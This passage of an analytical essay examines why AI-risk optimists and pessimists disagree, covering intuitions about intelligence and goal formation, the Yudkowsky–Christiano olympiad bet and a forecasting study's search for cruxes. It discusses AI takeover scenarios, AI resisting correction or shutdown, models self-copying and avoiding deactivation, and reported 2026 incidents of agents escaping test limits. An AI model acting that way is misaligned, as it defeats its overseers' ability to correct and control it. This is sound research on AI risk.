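People can make that harder by agreeing beforehand which results would count. Narayanan and Kapoor have planned something similar with their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents. They want it to give early warning of when agents cross the capability thresholds for transforming particular fields. They describe such thresholds as necessary for large effects in the world but not always sufficient. An agent that crossed one would therefore test their claims about outside limits, and both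 sides would have to watch whether those limits held.

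## Rival intuitions about intelligence, optimization and history

Narayanan, Kapoor and Alexander disagree about adoption and control partly because they started with different beliefs about what intelligence is, what training does to a machine, how quickly the world changes and which arguments deserve trust. People mostly hold such beliefs as intuitions, favoring one answer well before they can defend it. If the disagreements over AI risk come as a bundle, these intuitions may be what links them. That depends on whether a person who gave up one intuition would have to give up the others, and whether evidence could ever make them do so.

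### Whether more intelligence keeps paying off

Pessimists tend to see intelligence as one general capacity. On this view, people have more of it than chimpanzees, a machine could have far more than people, and whoever has the most eventually gets their way. Optimists tend to see intelligence as a collection of skills, each of which depends on data, tools and institutions. For example, a brilliant chemist discovers very little without a laboratory, and a brilliant lawyer can't make the courts hear cases faster.

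Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is poorly defined when people compare species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They also think power, "the ability to modify one's environment", matters rather than intelligence, and that people have greatly increased their power through technology.

In reply to the objection that intelligence has several dimensions, Alexander's article for the AI Futures Project borrows from a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of objection to jokingly argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size also has several dimensions, and it isn't obvious whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, Alexander thinks there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but that Mozart was certainly cleverer than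 a tree shrew, and that you couldn't predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this.

This answers the complaint about definitions but not the point about power. A machine could be as far above people in intelligence as people are above shrews and still have to wait three years for a drug trial. The substantive disagreement is about how soon extra intelligence stops helping, and people can test that task by task.

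Forecasting is the task the two sides have argued about most. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event has a chance p and the forecaster says q, their average score is:

p × (1 − p) + (p − q)²

Some forecasting error remains however skilled the forecaster is. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% has an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, and a perfect forecaster has 0.21. Even a superintelligence could therefore improve on the first forecaster only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor see elections in roughly this way.

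But 0.21 is the floor only for forecasters with a given understanding of the events. Suppose a better forecaster can sort a hundred of these events into fifty that are 90% likely and fifty that are 50% likely. The floor then drops to 0.17, four times the improvement from correcting the 60% forecast. A measurable version of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists is whether more intelligent forecasters would keep finding such distinctions in the same public information or would soon run out of them.

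The results would not count equally for both sides. Alexander admits that forecasting is a well-chosen example, more likely to be near its limit than, say, energy generation. If AI stalls at the human level in forecasting, a pessimist can still reasonably expect large gains elsewhere. If AI pulls far ahead, the optimists will have been wrong about an example they chose.

### Whether training produces goals

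A pessimist would say that training selects for results, and that systems get more results if they pursue them steadily across different settings and around obstacles, including being switched off. An optimist would say that developers shape a system's behaviour in training, as engineers shape any product, and can retrain it, filter its output or restrict what it can access when it misbehaves.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on audits before release and monitoring afterwards. They accept that training models to behave well has reduced harmful output, but they object to treating a model as "a humanlike system to which we can defer safety decisions". Such a model would need a lot of personal information about users to judge whether they mean harm. Giving it that information would break the basic security rule that a program should have only the access its job requires.

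Alexander agrees that these measures might work indefinitely if AI never becomes very capable or agentic. For stronger AI, he borrows a joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing you do to your computer will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore worry constantly about whose side their own staff are on, which ordinary computer security can mostly ignore. The analogy is apt if advanced AI would be an adversary, which the optimist doubts.

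One argument for expecting AI to be an adversary starts from coherence. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and who will pay a penny for each swap, can end up with the drink they started with and three pennies poorer. Training that punishes waste should remove circular preferences like these, and a system without them behaves as if it were maximising something. But a system that answers each question well and then stops also avoids such losses, and it has no long-term goals. So coherence alone isn't enough, and a pessimist must also claim that long and difficult tasks train a system to care about distant outcomes.

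People disagree about whether anyone can test that claim yet. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends the search for a mathematical theory of agents, meaning things that pursue goals. Altair can't experiment on powerful agents because none exist, and says that requests for experiments feel like being asked "why I haven't soldered up a prototype". An anonymous critic in the comments replies that humans exist, and so do language models that are somewhat agentic and easy to study. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. The critic most wants to know which aspects of people and machines the word "agent" fits, since it describes people well in some ways and badly in others.

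A testable version might be that systems that learn to do longer tasks will resist interruption more often in settings where nobody has rewarded resistance. A rising trend should worry optimists, while a flat one should reassure pessimists, though some of them very little. The critic quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" without any clearly separate goal. Soares thinks that what such a mind eventually does depends on how it "irons out the tensions within itself over time". Someone who agrees with him would expect muddled results from early systems and still fear later ones.

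### Extinct mammals and electric factories

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups in their study reasoned from different parts of history. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, spread. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to go extinct quickly. Narayanan's example of factories taking 40 years to make good use of electricity fits the sceptics' view.

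Both pieces of history are sound, but the factories are evidence about how long organisations need to absorb a new tool, while the mammals are evidence about how a weaker party fares once a stronger one is present. A person can consistently expect slow adoption followed by displacement, and the sceptics in the study came close to this view. They and the concerned participants estimated when AI would have displaced humans as the main force deciding what happens, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median estimate was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. So the typical sceptic expected something like the arrival of a stronger species, though not necessarily a hostile one, about four centuries later than the typical concerned participant.

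Electricity is the easier comparison to test because it implies a rate at which AI should spread. The two sides interpret the early adoption figures differently. In August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost much more, and that people used AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Alexander thinks hours are a bad measure because brief use can have large effects. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government could have gotten its tariff rates from one conversation with a chatbot.

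The two sides also look at different users. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance claims, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think caution explains this, and mention a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. To test a prediction of "slow" or "fast" adoption, the two sides would have to agree in advance whether to count hospitals or doctors.

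The mammal comparison is harder to test, since a more capable successor to humanity would arrive only once. But the details of the extinctions matter. Many more large animals survived in Africa, where they evolved alongside people, than in Australia or the Americas, which people reached as practised hunters. A common explanation is that African animals had time to adapt. If that's right, even someone who prefers the mammal comparison to the factory one should care a lot about how fast AI advances, and an optimist who expects gradual progress can accept the comparison and find it fairly reassuring.

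Alexander's team doesn't expect a sudden jump in AI progress either. He compares its forecasts to the face of Mount Everest, which is perfectly continuous but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. Progress can be gradual in this sense and still be too fast for people to adapt to, which is what matters.

### Long arguments, base rates and demonstrations

Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the concerned group gave more weight than the sceptics to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future, and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

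A difference in how much people trust arguments of this kind could account for the whole gap. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six steps, and two people both give each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold. Multiplying these gives 26%. One person thinks there is a 70% chance that an argument of this kind describes the world at all. The other has seen many clever arguments fail and says 2%. If the argument turns out to be useless, both fall back on a base rate of 0.1%, estimated from how often comparable things have happened. The first person's estimate is then 0.7 × 26% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 18%, and the second's is about 0.6%, even though they agree on every step of the argument.

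The economist Tyler Cowen described a similar split on 3 March 2020. "Growthers" looked at how fast the new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan and extrapolated. "Base-raters" thought the world was hard to model and that most things, most of the time, don't change quickly. Cowen noted that research on superforecasters supports the base-raters' habits, but he leaned slightly towards the growthers. Alexander, whose comparison with Covid draws on this episode, raises the objection that he could have picked the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 instead. He says he is asking only that people act on their best judgment when they are uncertain. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much weight to give a six-step argument.

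Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations effectively ruled out an impact, and Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. Alexander could agree and still ask what people should do while that research is going on.

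The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described a version of this split among people who study AI safety in a 2022 essay, "More Is Different for AI". Researchers who take what he calls the engineering approach start from existing systems and their faults. Those who take the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and are willing to reason from thought experiments, such as an AI that turns the world into paperclips. Steinhardt came from the engineering side but concluded that most machine learning researchers underrate philosophy. His evidence was that as systems grew, they had repeatedly gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, which suggests that present systems are a poor guide to future ones. He also thought the philosophers underrated data.

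A history of surprises is a good argument for taking thought experiments seriously, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them. It makes another surprise likely, but not specifically the one described by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the paperclip example famous.

Somebody could test this intuition by collecting old arguments with several steps and counting how many of their conclusions came true. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others, and whether the same people trust such arguments in other debates. Until someone does this, both sides can choose their examples. In the comments under Altair's post, the critic says that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another commenter answers with Turing machines and Einstein's thought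 experiments, and adds that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic makes the strongest point in the exchange by replying that people can learn from a failed experiment that they were wrong, but may not find out if they never run one.

### Realism about rationality

In his September 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried to trace several disputes in his field to one background belief. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't do the same for evolutionary fitness, because an organism's fitness depends on its entire body and environment. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligence is more like momentum than fitness.

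Ngo thought realism about rationality made several ideas feel natural, including that there is one ideal decision theory, that AGI will very probably be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are bad even if they never cause trouble. He connected his doubts about this mindset with his doubts about MIRI's theoretical work, which the institute called "highly reliable agent designs". If he was right, researchers were arguing separately about many things that depended on one belief, as in Tyre's Moon example. One reader said the phrase "realism about rationality" named a crux they shared with people at MIRI and spared them an endless debate.

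Abram Demski, one of the people Ngo had in mind, was doing this kind of research at MIRI. He denied that there was any "true rationality" and said the belief wasn't a crux for him. He worked on the theory because he was still confused about what agency was, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless while people were so confused. He and Rohin Shah, who had worked with Cottier on the 2019 map of hypotheses, then looked for a better way to state their disagreement. They settled on whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on in layers, as programmers build software on logic gates without having to think about the gates.

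*Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, opens with a warning that people disagree about what the disagreement is. On its tentative reading, Ngo doubted that a mathematical theory of rationality exists, while Shah doubted mainly that one would help make AI safe. Another participant later concluded that the argument had lasted so long partly because they all had different things in mind. Shah took denying realism to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as exact as the theory of liberalism, whereas Demski was thinking of population genetics, which is heavily mathematical.

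Rice and Manheim (2022), building on Rice's earlier summary of the debate, set out four arguments for MIRI's programme that show why realism was a poor crux. One depends on a theory exact enough for engineers to build a safe AI from it, while another requires only that researchers become less confused. Demski could give up the first argument, which required realism, and still defend the programme with the second. The arguments also concern which research is worth doing, and people who agree about that may put the risk of catastrophe at very different levels.

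In a 2025 comment under Altair's post, Ngo said his position had shifted dramatically and that he now held something very close to the realism he had criticised. He wants people to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment. This is some distance from the idealised decision-makers he associated with realism in 2018, so he has adopted only part of the outlook he described then.

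### Which links are logical

The table sets out what would happen if a typical pessimist gave up each of the four intuitions.

| Intuition given up | What would have to change | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence scales far past humans and brings power | The mammal comparison loses most of its force, because it relies on the newcomer being much more capable | Expecting AI to have goals, and trusting long arguments |
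| Training tends to produce coherent goals | Fear of an AI that resists correction, and much of the mammal comparison | Belief in superhuman ability, and fear that people will misuse it |
| The mammals are the best historical guide | Very little, since the other intuitions can support the same conclusion | Almost everything |
| Arguments of several steps deserve trust | Confidence about the goals of systems nobody has built | Belief that abilities will grow, which rests partly on measurements |

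The intuitions about intelligence and optimization don't imply each other. A system could be extremely able and have no aims of its own, or have stubborn aims and little ability. Someone who fears an AI takeover has to hold both intuitions, while an optimist needs to reject only one. So one optimist may think AI's abilities will soon reach their limit, while another expects superhuman machines that do as they are told. Pessimists of this kind will therefore look more like a school of thought than optimists do, even if neither group reasons better.

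The method a person trusts doesn't imply or contradict any claim about AI, but it affects how much evidence they think they have for the other three intuitions. Someone who trusts base rates also still has to decide which base rate from history applies. People often associate base rates with the slow spread of electricity, but "more capable species tend to displace less capable ones" is a base rate too.

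Intuitions about intelligence and about method also resemble each other, and people could easily mistake the resemblance for a logical connection. If you think that no mind gets far without experiments, you'll probably doubt that AI can think its way past human science, and you'll probably distrust people who try to reason their way to conclusions about AI. But a person can hold one view without the other, as Conor Leahy does. He has campaigned for years against a race to superintelligence, yet in a remark quoted by the critic of Altair's post, he says that people reason very badly through long abstract arguments unless they keep checking them against the world. That is consistent with his campaign, because a machine might not share the weakness.

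Soares fears AI but expects the first systems to be muddled, which sounds more like an optimist's view. Steinhardt's observations of present systems have led him to doubt that they are a good guide to future ones. The typical sceptic in the institute's study accepts much of the pessimists' view of intelligence, and thinks powerful AI about as likely to arrive by 2100 as the concerned group does. Some sceptics added that a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that an AI would need physical abilities to do severe harm.

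These combinations affect which evidence is worth collecting. A sceptic who already expects very capable machines has little to learn from another benchmark record, but might learn a lot from seeing an AI try to stop its operators from correcting it. The same demonstration would matter less to Soares, who already expects a catastrophe. If the AI behaved well, he could say that it hadn't yet resolved its internal tensions.

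## What happened when opponents searched for cruxes

One way to handle a dispute like this is to look for a question on which the two sides would make different forecasts, then wait for the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano tried this in 2021. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people try it for eight weeks, with moderators and a method for scoring the questions they proposed.

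### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano are both pessimists, but they expect different things to happen on the way to superintelligence. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that weaker AI systems would transform the economy first, so growth would visibly speed up well before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks the world could still look fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives. They debated this in writing in September 2021 and disagreed even about the past, including how big a jump AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, had been.

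They then looked for a bet. Yudkowsky named several events that Christiano thought could happen and that Yudkowsky considered more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. Christiano's replies, in the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), suggest why this produced so little. He didn't expect many programmers ever to earn more than $10 million, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on training a single model until after people had faced the danger. But he gave a chance of more than 25% to four consecutive years of real economic growth above 10% before 2045.

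He was happy to bet on that growth, but Yudkowsky would have had almost no way to collect. Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only if the end of the world looked so close that there was no longer time for four years of such growth. The two also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time. Their theories differ most about the last few years before superintelligence, and neither man would get much use out of winnings that arrived then.

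Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano put the chance of a gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky put it above 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market on the same question, reproduces Christiano's rule for picking that problem, which is usually the sixth.

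Christiano worked out how much each result should shift the trust of an observer who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally. He gave an AI winning gold an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so if an AI won, the observer should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI won, the observer should trust Christiano only about a tenth more than Yudkowsky, a shift of about an eighth of a bit.

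Neither man could expect to gain much from this bet. By his own estimate, Yudkowsky had a 16% chance of gaining one bit of evidence and an 84% chance of losing about an eighth of a bit, for an average gain of a twentieth of a bit. He would have needed about twenty such bets to expect his weight to double. Someone who was 99% sure of Christiano's picture should still be 98% sure of it after a gold medal. One commenter thought even a doubling was far too large a reward, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that their views weren't particularly careful and that it would be reasonable not to update very much.

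A medal was also a noisy measure of what they disagreed about. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that some years' problems suit specialised software. In 2015, a program built for the purpose might have solved the five easiest problems without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano knew this. He was confident that the hardest problems were out of reach for machines, but he raised his estimated chance of a gold medal because a program would get four attempts and might be lucky in one of them.

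He also wished that, in the bet, his own estimate had been nearer 50% and Yudkowsky had held the more surprising view. "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined", he wrote in the same discussion. The bet fits that description, since it was the only test the two could agree on after arguing at length, and it had little to do with their reasons for disagreeing.

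### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together to locate or settle their disagreement. The institute published the results in 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The team began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population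 below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes together, usually with a moderator. Between calls, they argued on a private forum. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays, which make the case for concern, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. So the study was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would.

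Estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points but only about 8% of it in log-odds. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. However, three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their mean fell slightly.

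A common complaint about the earlier tournament was that its superforecasters had never properly taken in the arguments. This study makes that hard to maintain. In a final survey, the concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics summarised the other side about as well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since listing someone's arguments is a low bar for understanding them, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

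The disagreement also went beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

### Different cruxes for each group

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions, on which each person spent about ten minutes, and then chose four for longer forecasts of about an hour. All but one of the questions were due to resolve by about 2030.

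The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Some version of this question would narrow the disagreement more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up came first for only seven pairs.

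Even so, resolving the crux would not narrow the disagreement by much. The report calls the sceptic in the middle-ranked pair Blake and the concerned participant Yael. The table shows their answers.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
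| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the evaluators found all three abilities, Blake and Yael would be further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly any more. They would come closer only if the evaluators did not find all three, which both think is more likely. Using a compromise between their two forecasts, the institute calculates that answering the question should remove 5.35% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point.

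The answer could reduce disagreement much more for some pairs. For example, Flint, a sceptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, while Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%. The institute expects the answer to remove about 23% of their disagreement.

Apart from this question, the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The next table shows some of the most informative questions for each group. It gives the value of each answer to the median member of each group, as a share of the highest value any question could have.

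| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Worth to concerned | Worth to sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | about 0% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
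| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |

The top crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as evidence, since if people whose reasoning you trust have become more worried by 2030, something worrying has probably happened. But this trust was limited in both groups. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would make no difference to them. One, Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

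That question was also the most divisive in the study. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move either way. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, they should expect to end up about 10% further apart.

Several popular topics in public debate were not cruxes. In both groups, the median member's estimate of AI risk would not have changed depending on whether American economic growth averaged 4% a year, whether AI wrote hit apps and academic review articles, or whether the US government required tests before companies release AI systems. The groups also roughly agreed about some near-term capabilities. Sceptics gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write long, bug-free programs by 2030, and the concerned group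 gave 65%.

The only question with a deadline after 2030 was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Concerned participants gave chances from 15% to 75%, while no sceptic went above 11.2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. Some reasoned that an economy growing that fast must contain very powerful AI, and others that people must have learned to control it. The answer would be very informative to the median concerned participant, but would leave the typical pair about 5% further apart.

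### Whether the rest is a worldview

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that near-term questions explain little of the disagreement, and that the two groups seem to have fundamental differences of worldview that go beyond AI. The first conclusion is well supported for the questions they tried. The second rests partly on elimination, and something other than worldview could explain the remaining disagreement.

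One is the period after 2030. The questions covered less than a tenth of the time between the study and 2100, and the groups disagreed widely about the rest of the century. Their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. When the institute asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including AI halving the population or making most people miserable, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. But the concerned group put 35% on such a disaster before 2100, and the sceptics 7.6%.

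A rough calculation shows how much of this disagreement the dates could explain. Suppose everyone thought AI had a 40% chance of causing one of these disasters once it displaced humans, and no chance before. The concerned group's 35% would then imply about an 88% chance that AI would displace humans before 2100, and the sceptics' 7.6% would imply a 19% chance. Those figures fit the two groups' dates fairly well. By the same reasoning, a concerned participant who accepted the sceptics' dates and changed nothing else would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe from 20% to about 4%.

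A single long-term crux could account for most of the gap in percentage points, but not all of it, because 4% is still 36 times the sceptics' 0.12%. On the log-odds scale, the dates account for only about a third of the gap. The rest must come from what people expect to happen once AI is in charge, and the survey supports this. The median chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics described futures in which AI remains a tool, people and AI gradually merge, or civilisation collapses and then recovers.

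The dates given for AI displacing humans are hard to interpret. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that really served their interests, or slowly turned themselves into artificial minds. Depending on how they read the question, two people who expected the same future could answer "2060" and "never", the answer three of the 11 sceptics gave.

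The unexplained disagreement could also lie in combinations of questions. The institute scored each question separately and says it doesn't know how people would react if several surprising things happened at once. This probably matters less than it might seem. Adding up the median effects of every question that would bring the groups closer, assuming no overlap, gives about 21% of the gap. The true total is probably lower, since in a world where AI can copy itself, it is also more likely to write better AI without permission.

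Several warnings together can matter more than the sum of their separate effects, since a sceptic might dismiss any one of them but not three. The questions about peers changing their minds partly test for this, because the superforecasters will have seen every warning by 2030 and a sceptic who trusts them can treat their opinion as a summary. But the question about superforecasters was still worth only 1.15% of the maximum to the median sceptic, mainly because sceptics thought a large change of opinion was unlikely.

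Some questions also captured important ideas poorly. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals were, but a question about published demonstrations of this had no value to the median member of either group. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce, and another said their answer depended entirely on who was judging.

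People may not know what would change their minds. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, their median answer was that this would raise their risk estimate to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, their median answer was 17%, below their original estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of how governments and the public responded to GPT-4. A questionnaire is therefore an unreliable way to find cruxes, if a crux is what would actually change someone's mind.

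The researchers also argue that if there were a decisive question, the two sides "would already disagree less". The earlier arithmetic showed an exception when people agree about what an event would mean but not about whether it will happen. None of the study's questions fit that exception for the typical participants. Where the groups disagreed most about an event, as with explosive growth, they also disagreed about what it would imply. The institute had also recruited its sceptics from people who put the risk below 1% in a long tournament where they could argue with experts. Anyone whose doubts rested on one simple factual dispute might have settled it there, so the study may have missed such people.

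The best direct evidence for a clash of worldviews is how the participants chose whom and what to trust. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will survive alongside something smarter than itself. This is a real difference in standards, and no forecast about 2030 bears on it directly. However, the study can't show how much of the gap it produces, because the institute observed the participants' worldviews without measuring them as it did the cruxes.

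### Predictions that came due

In July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that one of their models had performed at gold-medal level on that year's olympiad problems. The former juror had imagined a lucky win by a narrow program, but according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers had used general-purpose training methods instead of specialised mathematical tools. The model's answer to problem six was that it couldn't solve it.

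Before the contest, one of the bettors, apparently Christiano, wrote on Manifold that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems for gold. By that standard, Yudkowsky won. But Christiano's more confident prediction, about the hardest problem, held in this attempt, and he had said beforehand that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his mind somewhat less.

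Yudkowsky's win is less impressive than it looks, since he also thought a gold medal unlikely. In early 2022 one trader reported pushing the price on Manifold down from 58% to 40%, still far above either man's estimate. Another commenter had guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. By 2025, a reader returning to the discussion had lost track of the models behind the disagreement.

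The institute had asked a similar question in its earlier tournament, where superforecasters expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, five years before the experts' date and ten before the superforecasters'. In September 2025 the institute checked the tournament's forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. Across all the tournament's subjects, which also included climate and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate.

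These results favour the people who were more worried about AI, but not by enough to settle much. Suppose an observer trusted the two groups equally before the olympiad, and so put the chance of extinction from AI halfway between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, at about 1.7%. The experts had given the gold medal nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the observer treated the medal forecasts as equally strong evidence about who is right on extinction, they should now give the experts 79% of the weight and raise their estimate to about 2.4%. In practice the estimate should rise less, because being right about a mathematics contest is weak evidence about whether people can control later AI systems.

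The forecasts of the institute's 2026 expert panel, described earlier, put a rough limit on how far faster progress alone should change people's risk estimates. An expert who shared the panel's median forecasts and was certain progress would be slow, then learned this was completely wrong, would raise their risk estimate from 2% to 10%, still well below many pessimists' estimates.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had given even less weight to such achievements. One question was whether an AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, such as the Collatz conjecture or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics put the probability at 20% and the concerned group at 10%. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group would become slightly less worried if it happened.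 A proof would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement between them.

The opponents would learn more from the crux about dangerous abilities, but it may not resolve until the end of 2030. It resolves yes only if METR or a comparable evaluator finds that a model can make workable plans for copying itself without direct human help, obtain what it needs to keep running, and successfully resist being shut down. The evaluator has to show this in the real world or in a close simulation, but can decide what counts as effective. As of October 2026, no such evaluator appears to have concluded that leading models have all three abilities. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents had got past the limits of a test and into outside systems, but escaping from a test isn't enough under the question's rules.

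If an evaluator does reach that conclusion, the two groups' median forecasts imply that the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned group would stay at 25%. That would close about 40% of the gap in log-odds but leave the groups 24 percentage points apart. Some concerned participants would be reassured, because the finding would mean that people were testing AI well enough to catch the problem. One sceptic, James, had already said he wouldn't be very alarmed, because the abilities might barely qualify, the question didn't require the AI to harm anyone, and a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

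## What surveys and transcripts show about the structure of belief

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 22 people in depth, which is too few to show how beliefs about AI are related across a whole field. Surveys and recorded interviews can cover many more people but provide less detail about each one. Surveys show which beliefs tend to occur in the same people, and transcripts show where two people's stated arguments conflict.

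### What each structure predicts

The correlation between two sets of answers, r, measures how closely they go together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no connection. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one answer that you could predict from the other, which is 49% for a correlation of 0.7 and 6% for 0.25.

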